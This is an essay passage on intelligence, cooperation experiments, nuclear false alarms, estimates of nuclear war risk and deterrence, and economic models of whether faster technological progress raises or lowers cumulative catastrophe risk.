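Nobody can test the effect of intelligence on catastrophes directly, but economists have tested whether more intelligent people cooperate more. They often use the *prisoner's dilemma*, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

If the same two players meet repeatedly, each has a reason not to exploit the other. Suppose each player earns 48 a round if both cooperate and 25 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 50 and leaves the other with 12. If there is always a 75% chance of another round, a game lasts four rounds on average, so two players who always cooperate can expect 192 each. A player who defects at once, against a partner who then defects for the rest of the game, can expect 50 + (3 × 25) = 125. Defecting therefore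 gains the player 2 in the first round but lowers their expected total by 67.

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested participants' abstract reasoning, then had higher and lower scorers play repeated games for money in separate sessions. In the prisoner's dilemma with a 75% chance of another round, both groups initially cooperated at similar rates. Cooperation then rose until it was almost universal among the higher scorers, but declined among the lower scorers. Small differences in how players responded to a partner's cooperation accumulated over many games.

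The difference disappeared when the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%. With the payoffs in the example, that reduces the loss from defecting from 67 to 21, so there is less to gain from thinking ahead. They also found little difference in games where players mainly have to coordinate, such as the stag hunt. In that game, two players do best by hunting together, and neither can gain by abandoning a partner who keeps to the plan. Intelligence seems to have helped players resist a small immediate gain to get a larger one later, which is a narrower effect than making them kinder.

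In the same experiment, more agreeable and more conscientious groups cooperated more at first, but the effect faded. This gives some support to Harris's view that reasoning can improve conduct, at least when cooperation benefits those involved. However, agreeableness is not the same as altruism. The researchers also sorted people by existing ability, so they did not show what would happen if a treatment made someone more intelligent.

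Later experiments support part of the result. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), the same three economists again grouped some players by test score and mixed others together. The separated higher scorers again cooperated more, and lower scorers cooperated more in mixed groups. But in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, written with Marco Lambrecht, they found that telling players each other's scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Higher scorers trusted their partners less when they learned those partners had scored lower.

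Iván Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, sorted players by altruism and reasoning ability. Better reasoners cooperated less in single encounters but more in the first repeated game. With further practice, every group reached similarly high rates of cooperation, whatever its members' altruism or ability. Better reasoners may therefore adapt faster to what a situation rewards, and so show more restraint only when it benefits them.

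### Why cooperation within groups can make conflict worse

None of these players could destroy the others, and none fought on behalf of a group. Persson and Savulescu argue that humans evolved a sense of justice that applies mainly to their own group. They quote the primatologist Frans de Waal's suggestion that hostility to outsiders strengthened solidarity within groups until morality emerged. If so, people may be most willing to make sacrifices for one another when they are fighting another group.

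Suppose two groups have three members each, and every member has ten tokens. A token is worth 2 to a person who keeps it. If they give it to their group's war effort, each member of their own group gains 1 and each member of the other group loses 1. If everyone keeps their tokens, each person has 20. If one group gives everything while the other gives nothing, its members have 30 each and their rivals end up with a net loss of 10 each. If the members of both groups cooperate fully with their own side and give everything, everyone ends up with nothing.

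Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) used a game of this kind but let players help their own group without harming the other. Players made most of their contributions this way. Loyalty therefore need not produce aggression, but it can when people believe they can protect their own side only by harming their rivals. During the Second World War, well over 100,000 people worked together on the American atomic bomb project, and many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first.

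Repeated dealings can restrain rival groups as well as individuals, because each side expects the other to retaliate. This restraint weakens if one side thinks it can win so completely that the other will be unable to retaliate. More intelligent leaders might be better at seeing the value of continued peace, but also at finding a way to strike without retaliation.

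## Nuclear war as the test case

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a capability that could cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe. States have had them for 81 years, long enough to build safeguards, make mistakes and argue about whether the weapons prevent wars.

### From the laboratory to today's arsenals

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and were surprised to find barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Other researchers soon showed that each split releases more neutrons, so the chain reaction Szilard had imagined in 1933 might work in uranium. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced one in December 1942. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month,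 less than seven years after the Berlin experiment.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, which made war between two nuclear-armed sides possible. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about 700 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Hahn and Strassmann were not trying to build a weapon when they discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and nobody could have known how dangerous the discovery was before they made it.

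Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because the materials are much harder to make than in Bostrom's world of easy nuclear bombs. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were available for use, and the rest were awaiting dismantling. About 4,012 were deployed on missiles or at bomber bases, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. A separate count by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) for the Federation of American Scientists gives the same totals but 100 fewer deployed warheads.

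Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads, the United States 3,700 and China 620, according to SIPRI (2026), and the other six nuclear-armed states have about 1,025 between them. The world total has fallen by more than 80% from its peak of over 70,000 in the mid-1980s (L'Orient Today, *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*). It is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

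### Three false alarms

Both countries watch for an attack with satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and with radars, which track the missile in flight. If a warning looks convincing, the country's leader has to decide whether to launch missiles in response before an attack can disrupt the order. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) puts the time for this decision at up to half an hour, or almost none if the missiles seem to come from a nearby submarine.

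On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Officers called an emergency conference. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Meanwhile, staff checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert after about six minutes. Data from a training tape that simulated an attack had entered the live warning computers. NORAD later moved such tests to a separate site.

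The next false alarm came on 3 June 1980. Displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and seconds later they showed 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off from Hawaii. Officers then contacted NORAD, whose sensors had detected nothing, and ended the alert. The false warning returned three days later, and engineers traced it to a faulty chip that cost less than a dollar. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

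The Soviet alarm came just after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow when a satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Radars could not yet confirm or rule out the attack, because the missiles would still have been below the horizon. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

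### How safety measures can cause alarms

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American accidents of this kind to compare Perrow's theory of normal accidents with the work on high-reliability organisations. He had expected high-reliability theory to do better, because the military had a long record without an accidental nuclear explosion. But he found many more close calls in the archives than he had expected, and some began with measures commanders had adopted for safety.

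Several false alarms happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, so pilots of nuclear-armed fighters heard the signal to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

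A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. The Air Force had hurriedly turned their radar towards Cuba to provide extra warning. The operators were running a test tape of a simulated launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for an attack.

Scott Sagan's most worrying example is a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar there. If contact with the radar failed, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or the communication line had merely broken. After a fire on board, the aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. Ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could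 have destroyed the radar and cut off contact, just as commanders would have expected in a Soviet attack.

These cases show that each new sensor, alarm or patrol can produce a misleading signal. They don't show that safeguards make matters worse overall, because other safeguards stopped the alarms. The danger from a misleading signal depends on how much confirmation commanders require. Suppose two independent sensors each have a 1% chance of giving a false warning. If commanders respond only when both sensors agree, the chance that they respond to a false warning is 0.01%. If they respond to either sensor, it is nearly 2%, about 200 times as high.

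Barrett and colleagues assume that to confirm an attack, both countries need reports from both satellites and radars in calm periods, but may need only one of the two in a crisis. They cite the nuclear expert Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave intelligence about Soviet intentions the same weight as a satellite or radar report. In a tense period, that intelligence could count as one warning and a false report from a faulty sensor as the second.

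### Three ways to estimate the probability

A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Barrett and colleagues use one to estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed it was under attack. The yearly rate is

x = Σᵢ xᵢ × Πⱼ pᵢⱼ

where xᵢ is the number of false alarms of type i in a year and pᵢⱼ is the chance that safeguard j fails to stop one. The formula multiplies the chances along each route to war and then adds the routes together.

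Barrett and colleagues take their false-alarm figures from the United States between 1977 and 1983, the only years with public data. Each year, NORAD evaluated between 43 and 255 minor warnings and either zero or two serious ones. For crises between the two countries, they use a most likely rate of one in 50 years and an upper limit of three in 50 years.

The chance that a leader would believe a false warning and launch is the hardest to estimate. Barrett and colleagues know of only one false alarm that led a leader to consider a nuclear response. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a launch. For steps that have never failed, the model starts with every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, then updates on the record.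 After n successes and no failures, the average failure probability is 1/(n + 2). With 1995 as the only success, that is one in three, a result that comes mostly from the starting assumption.

Barrett and colleagues estimate a median 0.9% chance of inadvertent war each year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never launch in a calm period, the median falls to 0.3%. They warn that some of their inputs are probably too high, but also that the model leaves out many possible failures. Their results are more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the risk itself. For example, if both countries moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could confirm the other had done so, leaders would have more time to check a warning. In the model, this cuts the median risk by about two-thirds.

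A second approach is to ask people for their judgement. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters on how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, while a sample of the American public said 10%. The typical expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

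The third approach uses the record of no nuclear war since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year and each year is independent, a yearly risk above about 4% would have given less than a 5% chance of reaching 2026 without one. The record alone is not enough to distinguish between lower rates, such as 1% and 0.01%.

| Method | Event | Yearly chance | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
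| Fault tree, Barrett and colleagues | The United States or Russia launches after a false warning | 0.9% (range 0.02–7%) | Old American false-alarm rates still apply to both countries |
| Experts, Williams and colleagues | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | about 0.24% | Specialist knowledge helps people judge an event with no precedent |
| Superforecasters, Williams and colleagues | The same | about 0.05% | Skill at forecasting more ordinary events carries over |
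| No nuclear war since 1949 | Any nuclear war | below about 4% | The risk is constant and each year is independent |

The fault tree covers only one route to nuclear war between two countries, but its median is nearly four times the experts' estimate for all routes worldwide. Both estimates can be right only if most inadvertent wars would kill fewer than 10 million people. The experts may underestimate the danger of false alarms, or the starting assumption may lead Barrett and colleagues to overestimate the chance that a leader would launch. The fault tree's range is wide enough to include both survey estimates.

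Forecasts of nuclear war are hard to check even afterwards. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack happened, but if the estimate was right, there was an 80% chance of that. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* concludes that such estimates rest largely on intuition and range from 0% to 100%.

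### How many people a nuclear war could kill

Most deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. Soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air, and stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the land.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) followed this chain in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*. They put different amounts of soot into a climate model, used the results to estimate crop and fish harvests, and compared the remaining calories with what each country's population needs. Their main estimates assume that international food trade stops.

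| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 small weapons | 16 | 52 million | 930 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| The United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

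The amount of soot is the most disputed part of the estimate. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) simulated a fire after a nuclear explosion and found that only a small share of the soot reached the stratosphere. They concluded that a regional war would have little effect on the climate. Robock and other critics replied that the simulation ended too soon and used a suburban area of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a dense South Asian city. A later simulation at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the result depended heavily on how much fuel the fire had.

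Real fires give mixed evidence. The Hiroshima bomb started a firestorm, but the Nagasaki bomb, whose blast was partly blocked by hills, did not. In 1991 Carl Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across much of Asia, but the smoke stayed low and its effects were mostly regional. Smoke from large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 did reach the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and made it rise further.

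The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent assessment requested by the US Congress, divides the path from war to famine into six stages: the weapons used, the fires, the rise of the smoke, and the effects on climate, on ecosystems and on society. Uncertainty accumulates along the path and is especially large for the fires and for the effects on ecosystems and people. If the estimate for each stage could be wrong by a factor of two, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of 64, although independent errors would partly cancel, making an error of about fivefold more typical.

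The committee did not settle how many people would die. It recommended that American agencies organise systematic comparisons between models. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee wanted researchers to focus more on the range of possible outcomes and less on extreme cases. The assessment also left out radioactive fallout, which would add to the deaths.

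A war between the United States and Russia would cause an enormous famine even if it produced only a tenth of the soot Xia and colleagues assume, or 15 million tonnes. Their results for 16 million tonnes suggest that more than 900 million people would go without food. Trade and emergency changes to farming could lower that figure, while a breakdown in transport or public order could raise it. Either war would be a catastrophe, but neither estimate shows that humanity would die out or be permanently unable to rebuild.

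### Whether deterrence has kept the peace

Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, thought nuclear weapons had made the world safer. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that leaders start conventional wars because they misjudge who will win or what victory will cost. That mistake is hard to make about a nuclear war, because even a few surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's largest cities. A small force that can survive an attack is therefore enough to deter one, and leaders need no special wisdom to see the danger. Waltz expected the slow spread of nuclear weapons to make war less likely.

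Scott Sagan answered Kenneth Waltz in debates they published as a book in 1995. He argued that military organisations control the weapons, and their habits and interests may differ from those of the state. The American forces did not build a secure arsenal on their own initiative. In the early 1950s the Air Force kept its bombers at a few exposed bases until civilian analysts pointed out the danger. Many senior naval officers at first opposed missile submarines, which became the hardest American weapons to destroy. Newer nuclear states may make the same mistakes with less money and less time to correct them.

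Much of the disagreement is about different routes to war. Waltz's argument applies to leaders considering a deliberate attack. It is less reassuring about a leader who thinks an attack has begun, because that leader believes holding back can no longer prevent a nuclear war. Deterrence also depends on being ready to retaliate, and forces that can retaliate quickly make a false alarm more dangerous.

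India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and fought a war in Kashmir a year later. Supporters of Waltz can point out that the war stayed small, while Scott Sagan can reply that nuclear weapons didn't prevent it and may even have encouraged Pakistan to take the risk.

### How much peace would show a trend

The strongest evidence for deterrence seems to be the long peace, the absence of war between the great powers since the Second World War. But large wars are so irregular that a quiet period can happen by chance. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested whether the record since 1945 differs from what we would expect if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

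*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, a later chapter by Clauset (2019), examines 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and classes the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. There was a large war every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterwards. To see how often chance alone would produce such a difference, Clauset repeatedly simulated the record, keeping the dates on which the wars began but giving each war a size drawn at random from the whole record. In 62% of the simulated histories, there was a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003.

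Clauset then estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically unusual. Even if no large war had broken out after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended that possibility. In the same model, a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War happens about once every 161 years.

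This doesn't prove that the risk has stayed the same. Clauset says his test can rule out only a dramatic change, and in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* he accepts that a model with information about who fought, where and why might need fewer years to detect a change. The result also depends on how researchers measure war. *Decline of war or end of positive check? (2020)* finds little evidence that total battle deaths have declined, but does find a decline after dividing them by world population. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that this adjustment would nearly always produce an apparent decline. But *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths (2019)* describes work by Spagat and van Weezel that rejects the hypothesis of no change for some definitions of a large war.

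Data on all wars between states are also a poor test of Waltz's claim, which concerns states with nuclear weapons. Wars between non-nuclear states can continue even if nuclear deterrence works. Even a proven decline in great-power war would not show that nuclear weapons caused it. The spread of democracy, trade, alliances and international organisations could also have caused it, and the political scientist John Mueller has argued that memories of two world wars would have been enough to prevent a third.

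Deterrence would have to reduce the risk of conventional war a great deal to justify even a small risk of nuclear war. If it prevented every war on the scale of the Second World War, which killed about 80 million people, it would save about 500,000 lives a year at Clauset's rate of one such war every 161 years. A nuclear war that killed five billion people would outweigh that benefit if its yearly probability were above 1 in 10,000. For a nuclear war that killed one billion, the limit would be 1 in 2,000, about the same as the superforecasters' estimate for a war that kills at least 10 million. Waltz could still be right, because many wars in that category would kill far fewer than a billion people. But his case depends on large nuclear wars being very unlikely, as well as on deterrence preventing smaller wars.

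### Accuracy, sensors and the ability to retaliate

Waltz's argument also requires each side's weapons to survive an attack. A state that can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack has a *second-strike capability*. It can protect its missiles by putting them in strong concrete silos, hiding them in submarines or on mobile launchers, or building more of them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better technology is undermining the first two methods. (*Counterforce* means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.)

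Accuracy matters much more than explosive power against a silo. A common approximation for the chance that one warhead destroys its target is

P = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²)

where r is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and c is the distance from the target within which half of such warheads land. If the two distances are equal, the chance is 50%. If engineers halve c, it rises to 94%. They could get the same result by doubling r, but that would take a bomb eight times as powerful, because r grows only with the cube root of explosive power.

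Lieber and Press estimate that an American land-based missile had about a 54% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 74% in 2017. For a submarine-launched missile, the chance rose from 9% to 80%. They also argue that satellites, drones and other sensors make mobile missiles easier to find. Greater accuracy lets an attacker use smaller explosions with less fallout, which could make a first strike seem more acceptable.

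A first strike that is very likely to destroy any given silo can still leave the enemy with missiles to retaliate. If each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target and two strike each silo independently, each silo has a 96% chance of being destroyed. The attacker then has a 44% chance of destroying every silo in a country with 20. If the country has 200, about eight missiles should survive, and the chance of destroying every silo is below 1 in 3,000. Small arsenals are therefore much more exposed than large ones unless the smaller state can hide its weapons. This runs contrary to Waltz's view that a small force is enough.

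Critics of Lieber and Press reply that methods of hiding and protecting weapons are improving too. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that China could preserve its ability to retaliate against the United States, partly by making its mobile missiles harder to track. States can use decoys, dig tunnels, build quieter submarines and interfere with an enemy's sensors. The attacker also has to find nearly every weapon at the same moment, because the defender could retaliate with the few that survived.

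China is building more weapons as well as hiding them. Kristensen and Korda report that the US Department of Defense believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. China may also have begun to keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime, and it is developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda think China wants to strengthen its second-strike capability.

These measures could preserve deterrence but increase the risk of accidental war. A state that fears losing its missiles can prepare to launch them as soon as it detects an attack, but this gives officers like Petrov less time to recognise a mistake. The experts and superforecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues seem less worried about new detection technology, because their median estimate of nuclear risk did not change when they imagined missile submarines becoming easier to detect.

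### What 77 years without nuclear war can show

Nuclear weapons clearly support the first of the three claims, that capability adds new routes to catastrophe. They probably support the second, that it raises the yearly hazard. No earlier weapon could have killed a large share of humanity within a few years, and the Second World War killed about 3%. Even if deterrence prevents another war of that size, such a war would be smaller than the civilisation-scale catastrophe made possible by the weapons deterrence depends on. The size of the increase in hazard is uncertain because estimates of the probability and death toll of nuclear war vary widely.

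The nuclear case does not settle the third claim, about cumulative risk. A constant yearly chance of 0.05% becomes about 5% over a century, and 0.9% becomes about 60%. But states could lower that chance by changing how they deploy their weapons or giving them up, and the record doesn't show whether they will.

Survival so far is weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war is low. Suppose someone in 1949 thought a yearly risk of 1% and a yearly risk of 0.1% were equally likely. The chance of getting through the next 77 years without nuclear war would be 46% at the higher risk and 93% at the lower one. After 77 years without nuclear war, that person should put the probability of the lower risk at 67%, which leaves a one in three chance that the yearly risk is 1%.

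The objection that only survivors can study their own record matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because even a war that killed five billion people would leave about three billion alive. A bigger problem is that the conditions behind the record have changed, so the risk over the next 77 years may be different. For much of the period on record, treaties limited the long-range arsenals of the two largest nuclear powers, and China had only a few hundred warheads.

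## Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

While states keep nuclear weapons ready to fire, every year adds to the chance of nuclear war. If better technology or institutions will eventually make such a war very unlikely, getting them sooner would mean fewer dangerous years. But faster progress may also bring new weapons sooner and leave less time to prepare for them.

### Dangerous years and dangerous steps

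Suppose a society faces a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year during a dangerous phase. If the phase lasts 100 years, the society has a 61% chance of surviving it. If faster progress cuts the phase to 50 years, the chance rises to 78%.

Faster progress may also make each year more dangerous, so halving the phase helps only if the yearly risk less than doubles. If the yearly risk rose to 0.7%, the society would still gain, with a 70% chance of surviving the 50 years. At 1%, the chance falls back to 61% and the gain disappears.

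In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. *State risk* comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, so it grows with time. *Step risk* comes from making a particular change, such as testing a new technology, and ends once the change is complete. Moving faster reduces state risk but usually not step risk. Step risk is like the risk of crossing a minefield, which running twice as fast does not halve.

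Nuclear weapons have raised concerns about both one-time and continuing risks. Before the first test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Any such danger would have ended with the test, but the danger from nuclear arsenals has continued ever since.

Now suppose that the same society also has to take 20 dangerous steps before it is safe.

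| Pace | Risk per step | Chance of surviving the years | Chance of surviving the steps | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 61% | 82% | 50% |
| 50 years | 1% | 78% | 82% | 64% |
| 50 years | 2% | 78% | 67% | 52% |
| 50 years | 3% | 78% | 54% | 42% |

Doubling the pace helps here as long as it doesn't push the risk per step above about 2.2%.

### A model of growth and safety

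The most detailed economic case for speed is *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the December 2024 version, Aschenbrenner and Trammell begin with a world in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. Cumulative risk is then

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at each level of technology and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances there. A growing society passes through each level once, and a higher speed means less time at that level. Doubling the speed over any stretch therefore halves the risk from that stretch, even if the hazard is rising. People living through it would see the danger increase sooner and might wrongly conclude that acceleration had reduced their chances of long-term survival.

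In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model, a society that stops advancing faces the same hazard every year, so catastrophe is eventually certain. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might then be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's industrialisation and nuclear standoffs again.

None of this gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. If it never falls fast enough for X to be finite, catastrophe is certain anyway, and a temporary acceleration changes nothing. Aschenbrenner and Trammell therefore add a planner, an imagined decision-maker who sets policy for the whole world. Technology makes it possible to consume A, but the planner allows people to consume only a share x of that and gives up the rest for safety, through spending or through bans on risky production. The hazard rate becomes

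δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α is how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β is how strongly restraint lowers it. With α = 1 and β = 2, the values in their simulation, suppose that technology doubles. If people consume twice as much, the hazard doubles. If they consume the same amount as before, x halves and the hazard falls by half. For this to work, β has to be larger than α, since otherwise people could lower the hazard only by becoming poorer.

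The planner maximises people's expected welfare over time, giving less weight to later years. A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption and has less to lose, so the planner at first accepts every new technology, and the hazard rises. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, while survival becomes more valuable. Eventually the planner starts spending on safety, and the hazard falls.

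This rise and fall is called the *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality first rises and then falls as a country grows richer. Later economists proposed the same pattern for pollution.

Whether the hazard falls far enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually changes each year at the rate

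−g (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology. The hazard then falls exponentially, so the society has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, people continue to value extra consumption so much that the planner never makes the world safe enough, and catastrophe is certain in the long run. Aschenbrenner and Trammell cite economic estimates that put γ above 1.

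Aschenbrenner and Trammell's simulation starts in 1949, with technology growing at 2% a year and γ at 1.5. The hazard reaches about 0.1% a year in 2024 and peaks around 2049 at just under 0.2%. The chance of surviving indefinitely from 2024 onwards is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. Aschenbrenner and Trammell took the present hazard from a 2007 review of climate economics and chose a peak around 2049 to make the illustration clear, so these numbers are not forecasts.

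Safety in this model comes to require very large sacrifices of consumption. With the simulation's values, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year. Three centuries after the peak, people could consume about 400 times as much as they did at the peak, but the planner gives up around 97% of that for safety, so they consume only about ten times as much.

Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Aschenbrenner and Trammell think this figure is far too low, partly because it leaves out the cost of regulation. Low spending today is consistent with their model, in which the planner makes no sacrifice before risk peaks, but it also means there is little evidence yet for the later sacrifices the model predicts.

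### How the argument has changed

In an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner (2020) wrote alone, society divides its labour and research between consumer goods and safety. Faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the chance of long-term survival, and even a short period of stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's prospects.

*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of that version, shows how much the hazard depends on the scale of the economy. Let ε be how strongly consumer output raises the hazard, and b how strongly safety output lowers it. Doubling both kinds of output multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε−b). When ε is much larger than b, safety work cannot offset the added hazard, and catastrophe is inevitable.

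The 2024 version replaced this economy with technology that grows at a fixed rate. It also added the model without a planner and an analysis of step risk, which Aschenbrenner and Trammell call *transition risk*. They concluded that acceleration typically raises cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration itself adds enough danger.

In the December 2025 version, Aschenbrenner and Trammell criticise earlier economic work for treating stagnation as perfectly safe, which it cannot be if dangerous technologies already exist. They argue that the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases step risk and the safest growth rate may be finite. That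 rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

Suppose a society will reach safety in 100 years at its present pace of progress. Existing dangers add 0.5 percentage points to its yearly risk of catastrophe, whatever the pace. New experiments add another 0.125 points at the present pace, and this amount grows with the square of the pace.

| Pace | Years to safety | Yearly hazard | Chance of reaching safety |
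|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present pace | 200 | 0.53% | 35% |
| Present pace | 100 | 0.63% | 54% |
| Twice the present pace | 50 | 1.0% | 61% |
| Four times | 25 | 2.5% | 54% |
| Eight times | 12.5 | 8.5% | 35% |

The safest pace of progress is twice the present one, but it would be only a fifth of the present one if existing dangers added just 0.005% a year to the risk of catastrophe. The case for faster progress therefore depends on how dangerous the world already is, and estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war alone differ by more than a factor of ten.

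### When acceleration makes things worse

Step risk can reverse the argument if faster progress makes each step dangerous enough. In the 2024 version, Aschenbrenner and Trammell make the hazard proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress and ζ sets how strongly the hazard responds to it. If policy doesn't change, doubling the speed multiplies the risk from each stretch of progress by 2^(ζ−1). That risk stays the same if ζ is 1 and rises by 41% if ζ is 1.5.

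A good planner would respond to the extra danger by spending more on safety. Once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk in their model if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With the simulation's values of β and γ, the limit is 5, so acceleration would raise the risk only if the hazard were extremely sensitive to speed. But the formula assumes that one safety measure can cover every experiment under way. Aschenbrenner and Trammell note that this is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself.

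Uneven progress can reverse the argument even without step risk. In another of their examples, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. The factor falls because safety improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology, perhaps because institutions take time to learn. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2, which gives a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero, because society reaches each new danger before it has learned to control it.

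*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The first nuclear bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. If people did not speed up too, it would be as if they were awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. The paper claims that people would struggle to make good decisions in time, but not that such rapid progress would be worse overall.

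### How much risk growth can justify

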